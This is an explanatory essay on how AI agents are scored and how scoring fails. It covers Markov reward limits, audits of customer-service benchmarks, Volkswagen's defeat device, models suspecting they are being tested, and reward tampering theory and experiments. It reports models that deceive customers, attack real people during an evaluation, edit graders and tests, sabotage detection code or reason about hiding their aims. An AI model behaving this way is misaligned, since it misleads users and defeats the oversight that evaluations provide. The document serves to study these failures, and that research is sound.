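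The distinction doesn't depend on Nozick's controversial historical theory, on which holdings are just if people acquired them justly or received them through just transfers. Someone who favours equal shares can also object to a conviction based on planted evidence. A historical evaluator needs a value V(s₀, s₁, …, s_T) for the whole course of events, because V(s_T), the value of the last state, is the same for both refunds.

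### Tasks that step-by-step rewards cannot express

Reinforcement learning can reward an agent at every step, so its rewards can draw on more information than a final database contains. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* whether Markov rewards can express every task. A *Markov reward* may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier.

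"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways of stating a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, and as a ranking of sequences of events. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the same total from the starting state and every other policy earns less. The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes all four better than every alternative.

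Another of their examples has the same structure as a common office rule that two different people must sign for a payment. Suppose an agent chooses Ana or Ben to sign a request, then chooses one of them to sign the approval. At the second choice, the state doesn't show who signed the request. The points below are illustrative.

| Request signed by | Approval signed by | Points | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
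| Ana | Ben | 3 + 4 = 7 | yes |
| Ben | Ana | 2 + 1 = 3 | yes |
| Ana | Ana | 3 + 1 = 4 | no |
| Ben | Ben | 2 + 4 = 6 | no |

The acceptable rows add up to 10, and so do the unacceptable ones. The two totals would be equal whatever the points were, because each pair of rows uses each of the four numbers exactly once. So the acceptable rows can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, since their total would then have to be larger. Discounting the second step doesn't help, because it only rescales the points for the approval.

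For finite environments and policies that don't randomise, Abel and colleagues give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. When they ran it on random tasks in small environments, nearly every setting they tried included some tasks that no reward could express. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, though people don't choose their tasks at random. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) later gave exact conditions for three classes of task, including those with several objectives and those sensitive to risk.

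Despite the theorem, a designer can express many rules about procedure. The shop's rule about identity is one of them, provided that the state includes a mark showing that the agent has completed the check. The designer can then deduct points for any refund issued without the mark.

### Putting the history into the state

The signature problem also disappears if the state includes the name on the request, because the reward can then penalise a repeated name. More generally, if the state contains everything that has happened so far, a designer can score any finite run as a whole and give that score as the reward at the last step. A defender of end-state principles can likewise count past events as part of the end state, since "the agent skipped the check at 14:20" is still true at 15:00.

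This reply is correct but hard to apply. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards based on history partly because the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 actions. In practice, a designer would keep only a few facts about the past, and would have to know in advance which ones would matter.

The designer of a simulation can read facts about an agent's past actions directly, but a shop has to rely on its log. Suppose the log marks a customer's identity as checked whenever the agent opens the verification form. The entry is true in the sense that the form was opened, but an agent that ignores the answers gets the same mark, and the same reward, as one that checks them. Adding history to the state means the score is supposed to depend on what the agent did, but the evaluator still receives only an observation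 of that history.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much control a complete history requires. The researchers built ten websites for testing web agents. Each click goes to an underlying model of the site, which updates the page and records the step, so the relevant history can be recovered exactly. Three small agents had similar success rates, between 34% and 37%, but reached them differently. One found the right item in 49% of tasks and finished 74% of those, while another found it in 43% and finished 79%. The researchers were studying skill rather than harm, and they could recover the history because they had written the websites themselves.

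### What auditors found in successful runs

In 2026, two research groups audited customer-service agents by reading the whole conversation as well as checking the result. One used τ-bench, a popular test in which one language model works for a shop or an airline and another plays the customer. The agent must follow written rules and has tools for changing orders and bookings. Its score depends largely on whether the database ends up in the correct state.

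In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on these tasks, with four attempts at each, and had GPT-5 check the transcripts for six things. Four concerned the agent's integrity: whether it followed the rules, described them correctly, did what it claimed to have done and reported data accurately. The other two were whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Cao and colleagues call a success that fails any of these checks a *corrupt success*.

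| Model | Domain | Success rate | Success rate with all checks passed | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

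The checks reverse the ranking of Kimi and Mistral in retail and make the agents look much less dependable. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts on 58% of retail tasks, but did so without a violation on only 24%.

Some violations were broken rules, the largest category in GPT-5's airline runs. Others were false statements to the customer. Mistral miscalculated refunds and made up flight details. After a customer confirmed an action, GPT-5 sometimes promised to carry it out and then never did. A customer who is told the wrong refund amount may make plans based on it, even if the database holds the right one.

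Cao and colleagues hand-checked all 131 airline runs that the judge had called corrupt successes and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. This is good evidence for the flagged cases, but it can't show how many violations the judge missed. The judge, GPT-5, also graded its own transcripts along with its competitors', which may have favoured it. The checks count a slightly wrong description of a policy the same as an unauthorised cancellation, so the percentages measure how often something went wrong, not how much harm it did.

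Some of the benchmark's task definitions leave out legitimate ways of helping the customer, and parts of its scoring can contradict each other. Sometimes the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some of these runs were counted as successes by accident.

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) audited τ²-bench, a related benchmark. Their tool uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check each conversation against them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 (83%) of 58 runs that received a perfect score.

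That figure sounds worse than it is. In one example, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find clashes and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and got full marks on the benchmark. The tool flagged the agent for sending text and a tool call in the same message, for remarks such as saying the new itinerary "makes more sense", and for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. The missing check could matter if a cancellation failed silently, but the other two violations are close to etiquette. Sending text with a tool call made up 449 of the 723 violations that the tool counted in Claude's runs. In 11 other cases, Claude did sums itself when the rules required a calculator, including $248 + $259 = $507, which is correct.

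The three models that Sharma and colleagues tested had similar success rates, from 37.5% to 41.4%. But o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, changed accounts without the required identity check in 7 instances, and the other two never did. A shop that compared only their success rates would have missed this difference.

Sharma and colleagues tested only one benchmark and ran the AI judge once on each conversation. They checked a small number of its verdicts by hand and found no false alarms among 13 flagged violations. The rules that the tool extracts can also overlap, so it may penalise the same mistake twice. Both audits used models that were old by late 2026, and neither reliably estimates how often current agents break rules in real use. Both do show that scoring only results can miss many violations. In each case, the evidence was in the transcript, but the benchmark didn't use it.

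### Harm outside the logged system

Reading the transcript more carefully doesn't reveal a harm that happens outside the conversation. Suppose a man asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking for himself and his sister. He owns the account, the agent checks his identity, the rules allow the cancellation, and he rates the conversation five stars. His sister later arrives at the airport and finds she has no ticket. She wasn't a user of the agent, so nobody asked for her rating. If she complains, she may do so at the check-in desk, and her complaint may be stored in a different database.

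Every entry in the agent's log is true, and the agent may have passed all six of Cao and colleagues' checks, but the log was closed several days before the harm occurred. Showing raters a simulated outcome before they score, as Liang and colleagues did with their shopping chatbot, would help with delayed effects on the customer. It would help the sister only if someone thought to include her in the simulation. A side-effect penalty is similarly limited because it applies only to variables the agent represents.

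Social media companies record clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, and their ranking systems choose posts likely to produce more of them. These logs can be perfectly accurate about what people did, but they contain much less about whether people were glad to have seen the posts.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues measured this difference on Twitter in early 2023. They recruited 806 users and collected, for each user, both the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected and the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked the users how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

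Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Users reported that the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred its choices overall, but not its political tweets. Engagement, which counts angry and pleased replies alike, was therefore a reasonable guide to what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics.

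The researchers also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but may also have shown people fewer tweets from the other side. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one values giving users what they want to read compared with helping them understand their opponents, which can't be determined from the clicks or the survey answers.

This is good evidence of a gap between engagement and stated preference, because each user judged both selections. It's weaker evidence about wellbeing, because users reacted to single tweets shortly after seeing them, and their mood after months of reading the feed could be better or worse than those reactions suggest. The study also covered only one platform at one time, and didn't survey people who don't use Twitter but live with the politics it may affect.

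### The cars that passed their tests

A test result can be an entirely accurate record of how a system behaved on one occasion. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests. The software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, a car on rollers follows a standard pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the emissions controls fully. On the road, it made them less effective, and the cars produced 10 to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

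The cars did emit that little on the laboratory rollers, so checking the test records would have found no errors. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its next models, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017.

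The harm also fell largely on people who had nothing to do with the cars. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess pollution emitted up to that year by about 482,000 of these vehicles in the United States would cause around 59 early deaths, with a wide margin of error. Nobody could say whose deaths these were, and no log could record them as entries, because this kind of harm shows up only as a small increase in the rate of illness across a large population.

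A test of this kind fails only when the system can tell it from ordinary use and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a system misbehaves whenever it concludes that nobody is testing it. If it is right 90% of the time, both in tests and in ordinary use, it misbehaves in 10% of tests and 90% of ordinary use. If it can only guess, it misbehaves half the time in both, so the tests accurately show how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. If it behaves the same way whatever it concludes, the tests are accurate even if it recognises every one.

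### Models that suspect a test

Language models now often remark in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before their release, published a post on this and related trends, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. AISI warned that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) added in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

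In an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be being tested, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The evaluators could therefore rarely count on the model to take the scenario at face value, so good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than if the model had never considered the possibility.

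The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can recognise tests, because all of these cases were tests. A model that always produced the thought that it might be under evaluation would have scored 100%. Judging this ability would also require knowing how often Mythos 5.2 produces the same thought in ordinary use. A rate of 2% would make it an excellent detector of tests, while at 95% the thought would barely help distinguish tests from ordinary use.

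Researchers have some evidence from earlier models on whether models can tell tests from real deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined this question and also placed four models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The monthly research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of april 2026* describes a test environment that imitates the coding tool Claude Code. Models asked to tell its runs from AISI's real use of the tool did little better than chance. This is encouraging because at least some tests can be made realistic enough. But newer models may be better at telling the two apart, and a realistic environment can still contain a suspicious task.

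Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

A model may also consider that it is being tested and still do exactly what it would have done anyway. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this *evaluation invariance* and discusses the closest thing to a measurement of how often it is absent. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, the investigator found signs that the model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The audits differ from AISI's evaluation, so these results don't show that the model acted on 43 of every 96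 suspicions. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimated the size or direction of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

A model that suspects a test may behave better, as the cars did, but it may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

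Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right, because the model had described real people that way. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. To settle the disagreement, evaluators would have to vary what the model believes about being watched while keeping the task the same, or observe how it behaves in real use, because more runs of the same test would not separate the two explanations.

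## Tampering with the reward signal

Volkswagen's software changed how the cars behaved during testing but didn't alter the testing equipment. An agent with access to the equipment that evaluates it can also engage in *reward tampering*, by altering either the reward function or the information that function receives.

Everitt and colleagues separate two problems, tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input. An agent tampers with the *reward function* when it rewrites the program that computes the reward, or interferes with the feedback meant to correct that program. It tampers with the *input* when the program runs as written but receives false information. In one of their examples of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

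Not every influence on a reward counts as tampering. A user may legitimately update the reward function, and a robot's camera image changes whenever the robot turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input relative to what the designer intended. The agent tampers with the function if it breaks the conditions under which the designer expected the function to be right. It tampers with the input if it pushes the relationship between the world and the input outside its intended range. Someone therefore has to specify which part of the world is the scoring machinery, and which changes to it are allowed, before anyone can identify tampering from the agent's behaviour.

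In plain specification gaming, the machinery works and its readings are accurate. The agent that stepped back and forth over one arrow tile really did make each crossing it was rewarded for, and the mistake was to reward crossings. A robot that holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera is harder to classify, because the camera still shows what is in front of it, as its makers intended. Everitt and colleagues nevertheless count this as tampering with the input, because the photograph breaks the relationship that matters, the one between the dirt on the floor and the image.

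OpenAI's simulated hand is hard to classify by the same test. It blocked the camera's view of the object, but everyone expected the hand to move around in the picture. Whether it gamed the score or tampered with the input depends on how much blocking one considers normal. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a kind of gaming. Tampering with the reward function is easier to recognise and easier to prevent, since a file can be locked.

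### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which kinds of agent would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a *delusion box* that sits between the world and the agent's senses. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a program that the box applies to the observation that comes back. The box initially passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can give it any other program.

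They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent weighs every computable world that fits its experience so far, and the agents differ mainly in what they value.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward, a number from 0 to 1 in each observation | sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | observations that show its goal achieved, the sooner the better | writes the shortest sequence that counts as success |
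| Prediction-seeking | correct predictions of its next observation | produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P · 1. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, which assumes that honest work earns the maximum reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it at lower values of P. This threshold is about 67% if honest work earns 0.5, and about 91% if it earns 0.9.

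The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it gains only from observations that it could not have predicted. If it uses the delusion box to write its own observations, it learns only that it has a box. Many possible worlds contain such a box, and the agent can find out which of them it lives in only from the observations the world really sends, which using the box would block.

Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not rigorous theorems. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. This doesn't follow, because such an agent avoids deceiving itself but has no reason to clean an office or do anything else its owner wants unless doing so is informative.

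They also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a box can get the maximum reward for as long as it keeps running the same program, so the only remaining threat to its reward is a change to that program. In a simplified case with just two possible programs, its best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. An agent that tampers with its reward would therefore not necessarily be passive, since it might still act to protect that reward.

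### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues ask which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. They look for such goals by drawing *causal influence diagrams*. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

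The main rule is that affecting something can be useful to the agent only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. For an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent whose reward function can change, there are two short paths:

- action → next state of the world → reward
- action → next reward function → reward

Designers want the agent to earn reward by the first path. The second path means that the agent may also be able to increase its reward by rewriting the reward function. The diagram can't show that it would succeed, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For instance, rewriting the function gains nothing if it already gives the maximum reward in every state. If the second path were missing, however, the diagram would rule out the incentive to rewrite the function.

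A second rule is that if something affects the reward only through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to learn more from it. For example, a robot that must keep a room warm, and is rewarded for the actual warmth, may benefit from wiping the glass of a wall thermometer so that it can read the temperature, but it gains nothing by heating the thermometer.

Their running example is a grid with diamonds and rocks that an agent can push into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and not rocks, so each diamond in the goal is worth 1 point and each rock −1. By mistake, the reward function starts with these values reversed. Two squares hold the values for diamonds and rocks, and stepping on one switches its value between −1 and 1. If the agent visits the user, the user sets both values correctly. Because the value for rocks is already 1, an ordinary reward-maximising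 agent switches only the value for diamonds, which makes both 1, and pushes everything into the goal. With one diamond and two rocks, it receives 3 points at each step, while the true value is 1 − 2 = −1.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues credit the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with what may have been the first solution, in which the agent scores each possible future with its current reward function rather than the one it would have by then. In their notation, an ordinary agent at step k maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at a later step t and Θₜ is the reward function at that step. The modified agent maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which uses the reward function from step k for every later state.

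Suppose the cleaning robot could rewrite its reward program to give itself 1,000 points an hour for standing still. An ordinary agent predicts that it would receive those points, so it rewrites the program. The modified agent predicts the same future but scores it with today's program, which gives no points for standing in a dirty office, so it has no incentive to make the change. The diagram for the modified agent no longer has an arrow from the next reward function to the reward.

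An action may still affect reward indirectly, by changing the next reward function, which changes the next action and therefore the later state that is rewarded. If someone changes a robot's reward function tomorrow, the robot will then act worse by today's standards. A robot that takes this into account has a reason to keep its present function, including any mistakes in it. An agent can remove this indirect path too by planning as if its present function would govern all its later actions, even though it won't. Such an agent neither seeks nor resists a change to its function.

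Everitt and colleagues compare these designs on the grid. The values here again assume one diamond and two rocks.

| Agent | What it does | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | switches the diamond value to 1, delivers everything | −1 |
| Judges by present function, anticipates changes to it | avoids the user, delivers the rocks | −2 |
| Judges by present function, ignores changes to it | lets the user correct it, delivers the diamond | 1 |
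| Treats the user's wishes as something to find out | visits the user first, delivers the diamond | 1 |

The second agent never changes its function to raise its own reward, but it ends with the worst result because it protects an error in that function. Everitt and colleagues also count avoiding the user as tampering. Whether to build an agent that anticipates changes to its function depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting people correct it.

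The results for agents that judge by their present reward function assume that the function affects the world only through the agent's behavior, and that it scores states of the world, not later versions of itself. If other people can read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. For the agent that anticipates changes, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

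The last agent in the table treats the correct reward function as a fixed fact that it doesn't know, and the user's feedback as evidence about that fact. Falsifying the evidence would not change what the user wants, so the agent gains nothing by it. Better evidence would help the agent, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get some. The agent also needs a correct account of how feedback, including corrupted feedback, relates to the user's wishes. Nobody can learn that account from data inside the model, because the true reward is never observed. A related design avoids this problem by asking what the user would have specified if the agent had followed some harmless fixed policy, but this can take a lot of computation.

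None of this prevents an agent from deceiving its sensors. Suppose the robot's present function gives 10 points for a picture with no mess in it. The robot imagines capping the lens, predicts a black picture, applies today's function to it and gets 10 points. It has no need to change the function, because the function already rewards black pictures. Ring and Orseau make the same point in a footnote, saying that Schmidhuber's design would not keep an agent from using the delusion box.

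An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the lens clear, because it needs to see where it is going. It loses that reason if the two use separate cameras. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward based on the whole history of actions and observations can always avoid the problem, provided that some fixed policy reliably does the task. The designer can reward the agent for following that policy exactly, but a designer who could write the policy down would not need to train an agent. Everitt and colleagues also propose basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations, which requires a reliable way to interpret those beliefs.

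### Why a trained agent might tamper, and why it might not

The argument that a capable agent will tamper needs four premises:

1. The reward comes from a physical process, such as a program, a sensor or a person, that the agent's actions can affect.
2. Some way of affecting it brings more reward than doing the task, after allowing for the effort and the risk of correction.
3. The agent is able to find this way and carry it out.
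4. The agent chooses its actions for the reward it expects them to bring.

If all four premises are true, the agent tampers. The first is hard to avoid for any system that acts in the world where its reward is computed. The second depends on security, since a well-protected grader may be harder to attack than the task is to do. Everitt and colleagues doubt that such protection can keep up indefinitely as agents become more capable. The third is increasingly true of language-model agents, which can read and edit code.

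The fourth premise is the most disputed. It holds by definition for Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, but training a neural network doesn't guarantee it. Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, made this objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. In training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. This doesn't require the network to have reward as a goal, or even to represent it.

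Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The AI's computations at that moment are about rubbish and bins, so the button strengthens those computations. Later the AI learns how the button works and considers pressing it. Doing so would strengthen its tendency to press the button, which an AI that has come to care about rubbish has no reason to want. On this view, early tampering matters a great deal, because an AI that presses the button by chance early in training and gets rewarded becomes more likely to press it again. Otherwise it may acquire other aims first and keep them.

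One reply is that training can't remove a motive to pursue reward once it exists. Wherever honest work and tampering earn different rewards, a network that aims at reward earns at least as much as an equally skilled one that aims at the task, so the feedback never penalizes that motive. Turner's side can answer that this doesn't show which motive forms first, and that a network with settled aims may change little afterwards. How much the order of training matters in large networks is an open empirical question.

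Another reply is that language models have read about reinforcement learning, graders and reward hacking before their own reinforcement learning begins, and coding tasks often give them access to the tests. If a model sometimes alters the tests and the grader accepts the result, training strengthens that behaviour, just as it strengthened the copying of hints in Moya and colleagues' digit task. Turner's account allows for this, because the model was rewarded for tampering. It also shows that a model can learn to alter tests as a habit, without caring about reward. So an experiment in which a model tampers supports the first three premises more than the fourth.

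### Experiments on altered tests and graders

Denison and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first well-known experiment with a language model, reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. They then gave it access to a mock copy of its own training code, including the reward function, though they had never trained it to edit that code. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in 7 of these it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model that had not been trained on the series never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

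Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. The effect is small, and the researchers had designed each step to encourage the next. But the tampering is hard to explain as a simple habit of editing reward code, because the model had never been rewarded for doing so.

By 2025, evaluators were finding that models tampered with tests even when the evaluators weren't trying to provoke it. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that year that METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, had seen models try to raise their scores by changing tests or scoring code, often successfully. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but only 0.7% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that the model could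 see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. In some runs o3 altered the timer so that a slow program appeared fast. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

In November 2025 another group at Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, published a study of a model that learned to cheat in realistic training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They gave the model documents describing ways to make coding tests pass falsely, then trained it on tasks from Claude's own training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, which the training had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they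 simply asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in half of its responses.

Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the spread to other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost all the time. The other misbehaviour seems to have come largely from what the cheating implied about the model's character, and much less from altering a test result. Because the researchers supplied both the methods and the exploitable tasks, the experiment is good evidence of what happens when models learn to cheat, but weak evidence of how often they discover it unaided.

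Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, directly recorded edits to the grader. They asked agents to improve a machine-learning model, such as an image classifier, in a workspace that also contained the code that graded the result. The prompt did not suggest changing that code. Agents built on two open models, TinyLlama and Qwen, changed it in about half of their runs and often reported scores well above the true ones. When a separate, untouched copy of the grader computed the score, these edits did not affect it. Locking the grader this way increased the typical running time by 25% to 31%.

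The rate of one half combines two agent designs and is the same for both models, so one design may have changed the grader nearly every time and the other hardly ever. The experiment also included scripted attacks. With only the grader locked, every scripted attack still succeeded by reading the held-out test data during training. Blocking that access as well stopped all of them.

### Rates in recent models

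*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on longer tasks, such as searching logs, rebuilding damaged files and making programs faster. Every task had an honest solution. Thaman used a set of rules to search the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with evaluation code or settings. These are some of the results for the whole benchmark and for versions of the tasks that required more honest work but offered the same opportunities to cheat.

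| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Tampering accounted for at most 24% of all exploits, since the two most common kinds were skipping or faking required steps (31%) and finding answers in stray files (24%). For o3, though, tampering was the most common kind. In one case, a model reasoned that adjusting a speed test would be simpler and more reliable than writing a faster program.

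DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero started from the same base model. R1-Zero, which was then trained only with reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of 13.9%. The rate was 0.6% for V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples. This difference fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Thaman also tested a stricter environment, with protected grading files and less access to stray ones. Across all the models, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%).

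Most of the models in that benchmark were from 2024 and 2025. For newer ones, the main source is the *system card*, a report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's cards include tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, where the model should report the problem instead. The figures below are from Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Reward Hacking*.

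| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

These rates are much higher than Thaman's, largely because a model can't succeed on these tasks without cheating. They also include cheating that isn't tampering. In one computer-use task, the model is asked to forward an email that doesn't exist, and it cheats if it invents the email and sends it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reported that Mythos 5 was slightly worse than Mythos Preview on these computer-use tasks.

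*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the newest figures, from an outside test in November. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. In some runs, Fable 5.2 claimed to have used different numbers from those in its code, and peralice at first took these cases for grader errors. The research took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

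### Do trained models pursue the reward?

If altering tests is only a habit, it should appear where training rewarded it, whatever the model believes about the grader. A model that pursues a good grade should adapt when those beliefs change. Anthropic's June card contains some of the most direct evidence on this. The researchers searched coding runs from training for signs that the model had a grader in mind, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. The model they studied was a different version of Mythos 5 from the one they released.

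They often found such signs in the tasks where they thought a model could most easily exploit an AI grader. Usually the model seemed only to register that something would grade it, but sometimes it seemed to consider how the grader would interpret its actions. Both became more common during training, and the model's written text almost never mentioned either. The translation tool can produce false details, but a simpler measure of the same internal activity showed a similar pattern.

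When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model became less likely to flag minor choices as judgement calls, praise its own conduct or declare that it had followed instructions, and it earned less reward for such behaviour. The content of its solutions changed little. This is some evidence for the fourth premise, since the model's representation of a grader helped it earn reward, though mainly by changing how it presented its work.

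The same internal signs were rare when Anthropic's staff used the model for real coding work. This supports the conclusion that a model may adapt to a grader in training and mostly stop thinking about graders elsewhere, which is weaker than what the premise needs. The findings are compatible with Turner's claim that training doesn't make a network pursue reward by default, though it could come to do so. They fit less well with the idea that a model's aims are settled before it learns about its training, since the signs that it was thinking about a grader kept growing during training.

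peralice tested a model's beliefs about grading from outside. In a task that invited cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% and 53%). Fable 5.1 therefore looks more like a model acting out of habit, at least in this task. Fable 5.2 was responding to something about the test, but the result doesn't show what it wanted. A model in search of a good grade would cheat less if it thought the grader was checking for cheating, and so would a model that took the sentence as a reminder to behave well. To separate these, an experimenter could tell the model that the grader rewards shortcuts although the user would object to them, and see which it follows.

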